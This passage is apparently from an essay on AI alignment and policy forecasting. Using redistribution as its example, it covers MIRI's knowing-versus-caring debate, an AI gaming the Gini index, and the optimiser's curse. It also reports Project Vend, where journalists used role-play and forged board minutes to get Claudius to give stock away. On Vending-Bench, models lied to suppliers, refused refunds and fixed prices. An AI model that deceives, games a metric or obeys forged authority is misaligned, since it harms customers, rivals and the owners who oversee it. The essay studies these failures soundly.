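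He argues that programmers have to give an AI its first goals while it is still fairly simple and can't tell them where they have gone wrong. A later, far more intelligent version could explain the mistake in detail, but it would have no reason to switch to the goals they had meant to give it unless its existing goals gave it one. MIRI's researchers compare this to the way people understand that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but use contraception anyway.

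The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who had written an essay attacking the idea of a "dumb superintelligence", protested that his point was different. He wrote that an AI that forces happiness on people while they all object has failed to grasp what happiness involves, and that a machine that confused could hardly outwit humanity. This is a fair objection to stories in which the AI misreads its instructions, but it doesn't apply to Bensinger's genie, which reads them correctly.

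### What GPT-4 changed

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. That October, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI should take this as evidence that one part of alignment was easier than it had suggested.

Barnett's claim, which people often misstate, was about a task MIRI called value identification. This task lies between knowing human values and caring about them, and involves producing a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards, in a form that people can inspect and use. The owner of the Outcome Pump needed such a function but could supply only a distance. With GPT-4, the owner could describe each possible rescue in words and ask how good it would be. Barnett thought the answers were approaching the reliability of an average person's. He agreed that MIRI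 had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment as a whole was easy.

He distinguished this from understanding human values, because an AI that understands them may lie about them or say nothing. He also argued that MIRI had presented value identification as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

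Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He wrote that the hard part is getting something into the AI's preferences, and that getting it into the AI's predictions doesn't achieve that. Soares had made a similar point before Barnett's post, recalling that past writers assumed an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that the difficulty would be making it care about them.

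Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, but he thought this did little to help with alignment. He pointed out that a machine could always have called a random stranger to ask what is good, and that nobody thinks doing so solves any of the problem.

Barnett and his critics meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant a standard people can consult to judge how good an outcome is, while his critics meant the goals that guide the AI's choices. GPT-4 clearly provided much of that standard, but Barnett left open whether any human values were among its own goals. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his old essay saying that it was about how much an AI would have to *want*, and never about what an AI would be unable to predict.

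Barnett seems right on his narrow point. Things went badly for the pump's owner because there was no way to state the wish, and now there is one. The telephone comparison also understates GPT-4's usefulness, since a program can ask a model about each of ten thousand draft budgets, while nobody can phone a stranger about every one. Another participant in the debate suggested also using AI's skill with language to make a system reason in text that people can read.

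But a standard that works when someone consults it occasionally may fail when a planner searches for plans that score well on it. The previous section described the same problem in simulated economies, where a planner that tries many tax plans tends to pick one the model scores too highly. A judge as good as an average person will reject blowing up the building but may well approve a budget whose harm appears only in year six. Even a perfect standard would not help if the system had no goal of meeting it.

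Several people in the debate asked how anyone could tell whether a model cares. One answer was that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but that the important question is how robustly they care. Their concern might fail when they have a competing goal, meet an unfamiliar situation, or are under strong pressure to reach a target, all of which testers can create.

### Whether knowing makes caring more likely

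In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Carlsmith accepts that an AI can know something without caring about it, but thinks the order in which it learns things affects whether it will care. Evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. An LLM learns concepts like honesty and helpfulness from human text before developers begin to shape its behaviour. Later training can use those concepts, which raises the chance that they will guide what the AI does.

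Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems are strange underneath. He argues that strange motives are much more dangerous in an AI that people trust to reshape the world according to its own goals than in one that follows instructions and refuses certain actions. A budget planner only has to be the second kind. It doesn't need a perfect theory of a fair society if it reliably refuses to hide a harm from the government it works for. He also observes that when current models have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task or being helpful. (He was about to join Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote the essay in his own name.)

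### Told to lower measured inequality

Suppose a ministry gives an AI the single goal of lowering the Gini index, which is the average gap between two people's incomes divided by twice the average income. The country has four shop assistants who report 1,000 a month each and a surgeon who reports 6,000, so its Gini index is 0.40.

The AI raises the top tax rate, and the surgeon responds by leaving 4,000 a month in his company. He now reports 2,000, and the index drops to 0.13. The assistants have gained no money, the surgeon is about as rich as before, and the treasury has probably lost revenue. If he emigrates instead, the index falls to zero.

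For an AI with this goal, a better understanding of behavioural responses makes the outcome worse. It might produce this result by accident if it knew nothing about tax avoidance, but if it understood the surgeon well, it could do so on purpose by finding the tax rate at which the most income disappears from the records.

The ministry could change the AI's goal to the score that Zheng and colleagues gave their simulated planner, equality multiplied by total income. The country then starts at 0.6 × 10,000, or 6,000. Hiding the surgeon's income lowers the score to 5,200, and losing him lowers it to 4,000, so the AI would avoid both. But this score counts any fall in work as a loss, even when pregnant women and new mothers worked less because of the Kenyan transfers, and that rest probably helped save their babies. The ministry could add infant deaths to the score but, like the owner of the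 Outcome Pump, it would then have to look for the next thing it had left out.

A current LLM, asked in plain words to make incomes more equal, would very likely recognize that hiding the surgeon's income would not do so. The danger is greater if someone trains or rewards a system on the index itself.

Understanding and caring can combine in four ways.

| | Cares about the people affected | Cares only about the index |
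|---|---|---|
| **Understands how people respond** | Warns that the surgeon will use his company, and proposes taxing company profits at the same rate as salaries | Raises the top rate because the surgeon will use his company |
| **Does not understand** | Proposes the guaranteed income in good faith, using last year's tax records | Caps all pay at 2,000 and doesn't foresee that the hospital will lose its surgeon |

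The AI at the top right and the one at the bottom left can propose the same tax rise. To tell them apart, an examiner can ask how much income the surgeon will report after the rise. The well-meaning but naive AI will forecast 6,000, and the other will forecast 2,000 if it answers honestly. It might not, so the examiner should ask in a separate session, before the AI has any target to meet.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

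Nobody has let an AI run a benefit system to see which of the four it is. The closest evidence comes from AI systems that manage stock, set prices and deal with customers, where giving too much away loses money visibly.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the model that it owned the business, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, but it lost money.

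The biggest single loss came from metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Claudius could have looked up the cost with its search tool, although the mistake looks like missing knowledge.

The discounts are harder to explain. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering discounts again. It evidently understood the problem, at least during that conversation. It may then have lost track of the decision, since the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once and it relied on notes. Or it may have remembered the decision and given in to the next customer who asked. A tester could distinguish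 between these explanations by displaying the decision at the top of every conversation. If the discounts continued, forgetting couldn't be the cause.

Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests, and also named memory as a serious weakness. Neither explanation fits one incident. A customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online. Selling them would have pleased the customer and earned up to 85 dollars, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It also did nothing when a customer pointed out that it was selling Coke Zero for three dollars next to a fridge where staff could get the same drink for free. In both cases the customer had just told it the important fact, so it had not forgotten. It failed to act on what it had heard, much as the models in the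 Potemkin study failed to apply concepts they could define.

Claudius did refuse to stock sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, so a desire to please did not override everything else.

### The second attempt

For the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the shop better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. This is what we would expect if ignorance of costs had caused many of the early losses, but the model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

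Anthropic also added another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop more per customer than a discount. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A ministry that uses one copy of an AI to check another copy's budget may get as little protection.

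Some of the second-phase mistakes were about facts. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were eager to sign. When a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans trading onion futures, Seymour cancelled the deal at once. An agent that stops when someone mentions the law has a problem with knowing the law or recalling it at the right moment, not with its goals.

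Anthropic attributed many of the failures to training the models to be helpful, which it thought made them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This explanation is plausible for the refunds, but the project did not include a version of Claude without that training for comparison.

### The newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let *The Wall Street Journal* try the shop in its newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described the result in an account that To Vima republished. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

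The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. It declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which was supposed to last a day. Another journalist, Rob Barry, then invented a company rule that he said Claudius was breaking and told it to stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than 1,000 dollars in the red. The PlayStation, which the newsroom returned, cost several times the 80-dollar limit, so presumably a person let that order through.

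The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, and for a while it refused to lower its prices. Long then produced a forged document declaring the business a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the paper's staff, along with fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these on to Seymour, who gave in after the two discussed them, and everything was free again.

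These two collapses probably have different causes. In the first, a long and friendly argument seems to have displaced the original task, since no fact about the world made a Soviet past a sensible reason for a vending machine to charge nothing. In the second, the agents obeyed because they believed that the owners had changed their instructions. They were wrong about who had the authority to give orders, and they could have corrected the mistake by asking Andon Labs. The EconCausal models made a similar mistake when they trusted false research findings.

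Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. Someone could check this by presenting the forged minutes on the first morning, when the window is nearly empty. If the agents still accepted them, a full window would not be the cause. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use.

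The newsroom was a small redistribution scheme whose benefits went to whoever argued best. An AI that ruled on hardship claims under the guaranteed income could have the same weakness. It would then favour claimants with time, confidence and skill at producing official-looking documents over a shop assistant who filled in the form once and waited. This is the capture described in the earlier section on why redistribution fails, and here it would not require a bribe.

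All of this evidence comes from a small amount of trade. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, about 500 users and about $14,000 in sales, and the customers in these offices were trying to break the system.

### Newer models that play to win

Newer models have shown nearly the opposite fault. Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending business for a year. Epoch AI explains that the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs.

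Claude Opus 4.6 turned 500 dollars into just over 8,000 on average, according to Futurism. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Claude World, a site that summarises Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model got 40 per cent off from one supplier after telling him it was a loyal customer who bought only from him, when it had bought from his competitors. In its review of the year, the model listed refusing refunds among its successful strategies. In the "Arena" version, where several models run machines at the same location, it organised a price-fixing cartel.

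The office Claudius gave refunds too freely, and this model withheld them from customers who complained of faulty goods. A simple wish to please customers can't explain both. Each model may have followed the strongest pressure on it. In the office, that pressure came from dozens of people on Slack, and in the simulation it came from an instruction that mentioned only money. The models also differ, and complaints from simulated customers may affect a model less than a colleague's jokes do.

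A model can do less of this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels and that the testers found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind, but it also made less money, apparently as a result. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the old tactics returned with Claude Fable 5, which invented a rival quote to bargain with a supplier and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In the Arena, where it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations.

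In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 played the Arena version. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all three paid $1.50 for a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose 90 customers a day each buy a bottle from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. Under the agreement, each model sells 30 bottles a day and makes a profit of $19.50. Until its rivals notice the lower price, Sol sells all 90 and makes $57.60.

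Sol had to predict how its rivals would respond to an incentive and then use that prediction, so it's hard to argue that such a model understands incentives only in theory. Economics textbooks contain many simple cases like this one, but Sol applied the idea unprompted. According to TechFeed, it finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Opus 5 comes closest to the genie that knows but doesn't care. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed price floors and deals to divide up the products anyway. It broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Ignorance can't explain the price-fixing,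 because the model had written down that it could be illegal. But the model may have forgotten its own warning, since a run lasts thousands of messages. A tester could check this by repeating the warning just before each negotiation.

Even if the model remembered, "doesn't care" may be too strong. Only the final balance counts under the instructions, and a model that treats the exercise as a game may bluff, as honest people do at poker. Testers could check this by adding one sentence saying that the business must obey the law and refund faulty goods. If the cartels stopped, the fault would lie mostly in the goal the testers had set, as it did with the Outcome Pump. If they continued, the model would be disregarding both the law and its owner's instructions.

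Reassuring results on other tests may not carry over either. TechFeed notes that, days before these results came out, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both the results and that description can be true if a model that is honest in ordinary conversation becomes less honest when it has a number to maximise. Real businesses would be a better guide than simulated ones, and there are now more of them to study. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the vending project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026.

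### Trying this on a budget planner

An examiner could put the planner of the guaranteed income through similar checks. In the first session, with no plan at stake, the AI forecasts how many shop assistants would quit at an effective tax rate of 80 per cent and how much income surgeons would move into companies. In the second, the ministry asks it to lower the Gini index by a set amount, without mentioning incentives. If the AI ignores its earlier forecasts when it writes the plan, the examiner reads them back to it. If it then repairs the plan, it had the knowledge but failed to use it, which a standing reminder can often fix. It needs a different goal, and perhaps different training, if it admits the harm and keeps the plan anyway.

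The third session tests whether the AI will change its forecast to please someone. A minister who has already promised the scheme to voters spends 140 messages urging the AI to say that hardly anyone will quit. The AI should revise its forecast if he gives a good reason. But if he offers only impatience and flattery, and the AI lowers its forecast from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100, it has done so to please him.

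## What prediction errors would mean for alignment

Suppose the planner of the guaranteed income passes all three sessions. Its goals match the government's, it explains the 80 per cent rate correctly, and it doesn't change its forecast to please the minister. It predicts that 5 in 100 shop assistants will quit, and he adopts the plan. Then 20 in 100 quit, and the budget loses 160 million a month instead of 40 million.

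### A mistake or a failure of alignment

The planner made an ordinary mistake under one well-known definition of alignment. In a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He used the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

The definition concerns only motives. If an assistant believes you like apples and buys you some, Christiano counts it as aligned even if you prefer oranges. He also says an aligned assistant may fail to foresee a bad side effect, as the planner did. Teaching the planner more about shop assistants would make it better at planning, but not more aligned.

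Christiano prefers this narrow definition partly because he thinks the problems it leaves out are less urgent and need different techniques. A planner that misjudges people needs better data and will accept correction, whereas one that hides what it knows probably needs different training and may resist correction.

He grants that a broader definition would be defensible. The government asked for a plan that works, and its budget shortfall is the same size whatever the planner intended. The narrow definition can also mislead, because a minister who hears that a system is "aligned" may assume that somebody has checked its forecasts.

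But intent alignment requires more than meaning well. Christiano expects an aligned AI to decide when to ask what a person wants by weighing how much the decision matters against how sure it is. The same reasoning applies to facts, so a planner trying to help would report how unsure it was about the 5 in 100 figure and look for trials that could correct it. An examiner can test this by showing the planner its record of forecasts that were too low. The planner's motives are probably fine if it raises its next forecast, but may not be if it keeps giving the comfortable figure.

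### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner that tries many plans tends to pick one it overrates, as the simulated economies illustrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the forecasts are right on average.

Suppose an AI forecasts how much each of ten plans would raise the incomes of poor families. None of the plans would change them at all. Each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the forecasts fall between −5 and +5. The government adopts the plan with the highest forecast. The chance that all ten forecasts come out below zero is only 1 in 1,024, so the winner almost always looks good. On average, its forecast is

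$$5 \times 1.54 = 7.7$$

where 1.54 is the average value of the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The government expects incomes to rise by 7.7 per cent, and nothing happens.

Considering more plans makes the disappointment worse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the multiplier as about 0.85 for three options and about 2 for thirty.

| Worthless plans compared | Average forecast for the favourite |
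|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +4.2 |
| 10 | +7.7 |
| 30 | +10.2 |
| 1,000 | +16.2 |

The curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others. If three plans would raise incomes by 0, 5 and 10 per cent and the forecast errors are the same as before, the government picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time. The chosen plan falls short of its forecast by an average of 2.7 points. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper put the shortfall for such a case at less than half as much because of a simulation error. If the plans are 15 points apart, the shortfall almost disappears.

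Prediction errors can put the plans in the wrong order only if they differ from plan to plan. An AI that overstates all ten effects by 5 points still ranks the plans correctly, though the government will get a smaller effect than it expected.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with what the forecaster knew beforehand. If past plans of this type had true effects averaging zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the adjusted forecast is

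$$\text{adjusted} = \text{forecast} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = 2$ and $\sigma = 5$, a forecast of 7.7 shrinks to about 1.1. The adjustment can also change which plan ranks higher. A forecast of 4 with an error of 2 shrinks to 2, while a forecast of 8 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.3, so the plan with the lower forecast is the better choice.

The remedy works only if the planner has good values for $\tau$ and $\sigma$. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a search through a very wide range of options will also tend to find where those values are wrong. If an AI is overconfident about one unusual type of plan, it will shrink its forecasts for those plans too little and rank too many of them near the top.

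In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found a similar problem in a policy that several countries already use. Governments place refugees in cities, and an algorithm can recommend the city where each refugee seems most likely to find work. They simulated refugees for whom no method of matching could beat random assignment. When they applied a standard evaluation, which uses a statistical model to estimate how each refugee would have fared elsewhere, matching still appeared to raise employment by about 60 per cent. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22 to 75 per cent.

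Bastani and colleagues also show that the error can remain even when the model is accurate on past data, and even when researchers use separate data to choose the matches and to score them. They recommend relying on random assignment instead. If officials placed refugees at random in the past, some will have landed in the city the algorithm would have picked, and researchers can see how many of them found jobs. The simulation doesn't show that real matching fails. After hearing the criticism, one of the teams behind the published estimates produced new estimates that don't depend on such a model.

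### When the forecast becomes the target

The optimiser's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. People now usually put it more simply, saying that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

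| Name | What goes wrong | An example from redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks the luckiest error | The favourite among ten worthless plans |
| Extremal | The search reaches conditions where the old pattern no longer holds | An AI learns from withdrawal rates of 30 to 60 per cent and proposes 95 |
| Causal | Changing the measure directly breaks its link with the goal | Families with savings accounts are better off, so a ministry opens an empty account for everyone |
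| Adversarial | People with their own goals change what the measure records | The surgeon leaves his income in his company |

An AI that knew everything about the surgeon could avoid the adversarial effect, if that were its goal. Better knowledge also helps with the extremal and causal effects. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that nobody can avoid the regressional effect, because every measure is inexact.

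How much harm prediction errors do depends on how they are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that the top-scoring plan is worse than it looks but is still the best bet. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true effects, a higher score among the top-scoring plans can mean a worse plan.

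Tax and benefit rules can easily produce errors of this sort. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 plans and misjudges most of them by a few points. Ten contain a loophole like the December one, which the AI misses, so it overrates each of those plans by 50 points. Those ten will probably take the top ten places on its list. An examiner who records only the AI's average error would miss the problem, because these ten errors raise the average by only half a point. When a system searches through many plans, the size of its worst errors matters more than the average.

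### Many governments, one model

A single government's mistake harms one country, and other countries can learn from it. Suppose ten governments each have a 20 per cent chance of badly misjudging a benefit reform. If their errors are independent, two of them will fail on average, and the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same model, with the same 20 per cent chance of error, the average is still two, but there is a 20 per cent chance that they all fail, leaving no country that used a better forecast for the others to learn from.

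Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user but still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

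Forecasts show the same pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from a forecasting website, such as whether some event would happen by a certain date. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If $N$ forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

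$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For three models at 0.77, that comes to 1.2 forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model were worth about 1.4.

These correlations may overstate the problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any such measurement depends on what one assumes independent answers would look like, and that some questions are hard for everybody. Economists read the same journals, so the errors of ten finance ministries wouldn't be independent even without AI. Spiro looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to the website's human forecasters after ChatGPT came out. He found none, but his sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and those forecasters were much more accurate than the models. A ministry with few economists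 of its own might be more likely to adopt the models' errors.

Shared errors also weaken the popular safeguard of having one AI check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Checking advice when the results come late

Someone who trains an AI to write software can run the program and see whether it works. Policy advice is harder to check, partly because the results arrive slowly. Suppose an AI's forecasts of employment are 2 points too high on average, on top of random errors with a standard deviation of 5. An examiner would need about 25 results to distinguish that bias clearly from chance. A government that passes two large benefit reforms a year would need more than twelve years to collect them, or longer if each reform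 takes time to work, and it would have replaced the AI many times by then.

Even after a policy's results are known, experts may interpret them differently, as economists did with the New Jersey minimum wage. If developers train an AI on experts' ratings of its advice, it may learn which forecasts experts find convincing, and these are not always the accurate ones.

People can mistake a fluent explanation for evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the factual claims that people heard in conversations about British policy. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A minister who reads a clear account of why few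 people will quit is probably no better than these listeners at telling whether it is true.

### Will better models solve the problem?

One response is to wait for better models, since each generation has so far improved on many tasks. There is some support for this, because the best recent models beat a forecast of no effect on results they were very unlikely to have seen.

But a more capable planner will usually consider more plans as well. Suppose a new model halves the forecast error from 5 to 2.5 but compares 1,000 worthless plans instead of ten. Its top-ranked plan will have an average forecast of 8.1, slightly further from the true value of zero than the old model's 7.7. The government would have to limit the search or shrink the forecasts to benefit from the new model's greater accuracy.

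Even a more capable model can't learn how people respond to a permanent guaranteed income from data that nobody has collected. If models also continue to share more of their errors as they become more accurate, comparing them will reveal less about those errors. Waiting for better models should reduce the errors, perhaps by a lot, but a government still wouldn't know how large the remaining ones are.

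### Pilots, published forecasts and human decisions

Another response is to assume that the forecasts will sometimes be badly wrong and to limit the damage, most directly by piloting the policy in one region. If a region has 10,000 shop assistants and half of them quit, the budget loses 4 million a month, compared with 400 million if half quit nationwide.

A pilot also counters the optimiser's curse. The government chose its favourite plan partly because the forecast happened to err in that plan's favour, but that error doesn't affect the results of a new trial. If the plan is worthless, the trial will on average find an effect of zero. This protection disappears if the government pilots ten plans and adopts whichever does best, because it is then selecting for luck again. In that case it should run a second trial of the winner or shrink the estimated effect to allow for luck. A small, temporary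 pilot also can't fully show what a permanent national scheme would do to wages and prices.

Reversible steps help where a pilot is impossible. A government could start with a guarantee of 300 a month instead of 1,000 and raise it each year unless employment falls by more than an agreed amount. But some effects can't be undone. A surgeon who emigrated after a tax increase may not return when the increase is reversed, and Soviet officials could not bring back the cattle that peasants had slaughtered.

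Publishing the forecast before the policy starts takes almost no effort. The forecast should name the outcome, the date and a range, for example that 5 to 20 percent of shop assistants will have quit after two years. Nobody can then redefine success, and the public gains a record of which models are reliable. If ministries also publish which model they used, others can see when too many of them depend on the same one.

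Finally, the AI can leave the decision to people, though they may then block helpful actions they don't understand. In one story from Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, humans serve ants and may take only actions that ants can recognise. They identify a fungus that is killing the colonies and lead infected ants away, but they may not use a fungicide because no ant could understand one, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer is writing about an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, whereas a competent official can follow the reasoning behind a withdrawal rate in a benefit reform, so requiring human approval there should lose little.

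Delay can do more harm. The Kenyan cash transfers prevented about 19 infant deaths per 1,000 births in the households that received them. If a similar programme would work as well and reach households with 10,000 births a year, postponing it for a three-year pilot would lead to about 570 more infant deaths. Caution makes most sense for a plan like the guaranteed income, whose main effects are uncertain and could be expensive. Where good trials already exist, a government can introduce the programme district by district in random order and measure the effects as it goes.

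### An AI that predicts people well

Some people worry more about accurate predictions than about wrong ones. An AI that can forecast how people will respond to a benefit might also forecast how they will respond to an argument, and use that to advance its own goals or its owner's.

Hackenburg and colleagues' study, first released in June 2026, provides the best evidence on how persuasive these systems have become. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and humans tried to change people's minds in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a one-pound bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised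 the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

The results give only partial support to the worry that predicting people and persuading them are the same skill. The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more, rather than through insight into the listener. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the extra donations had no detectable lasting effect.

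Predictions can still aid manipulation in other ways. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments could already help a campaign choose between messages. A ministry that wants to save money could ask an AI how many eligible people would give up on a claim if the form had 5, 15 or 40 pages. An accurate answer would let it cut spending on the benefit without a vote in parliament. Here, as with the planner told to lower the Gini index, the harm comes from the goal the AI's skill is used for.

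This danger can occur together with wrong forecasts, because in Hackenburg's experiments true and false claims were about equally persuasive. An AI could therefore be poor at predicting what a reform will do and very good at convincing a minister that it will work. Pilots and published forecasts protect against both dangers, since they test what the AI said against what people then did.

### What forecasts cannot settle

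A more accurate forecast would not settle every disagreement about redistribution. Suppose two ministers accept the same forecast that a new tax on high incomes will lift 100,000 children out of poverty, reduce average income by 1 per cent and cause 500 surgeons to emigrate. One minister supports the tax because she thinks the children's gain matters more. The other opposes it, either because he gives more weight to the lost income or because he believes that people have a right to most of what they earn, whatever the consequences.

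Some developers have written rules for how their models should handle contested political questions. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer its own opinions. This reticence is meant for questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people dislike the answer. OpenAI tells its models in its Model Spec to describe the significant views fairly, give more attention to those with better evidence, and pursue no agenda of their own. The February 2025 version allows a model to write an argument for or against a social safety net, but not material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups.

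These rules suit an adviser that reports what the tax will do and leaves the choice to the ministers. They are harder to apply when the facts are in dispute. On minimum wages, an even-handed adviser should describe both sets of findings, but should not treat them as equally strong if one rests on better data. An adviser can also favour one side without stating an opinion, by leaving the emigrating surgeons or the children off its list of effects.

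An AI that designs a whole budget can't stay neutral in the same way, because it needs some rule for weighing the children's gain against the lost income. The ministry should set that rule itself and publish it. It can also ask the AI to design the budget under several rules, so both ministers can see how much of the plan depends on values they don't share.
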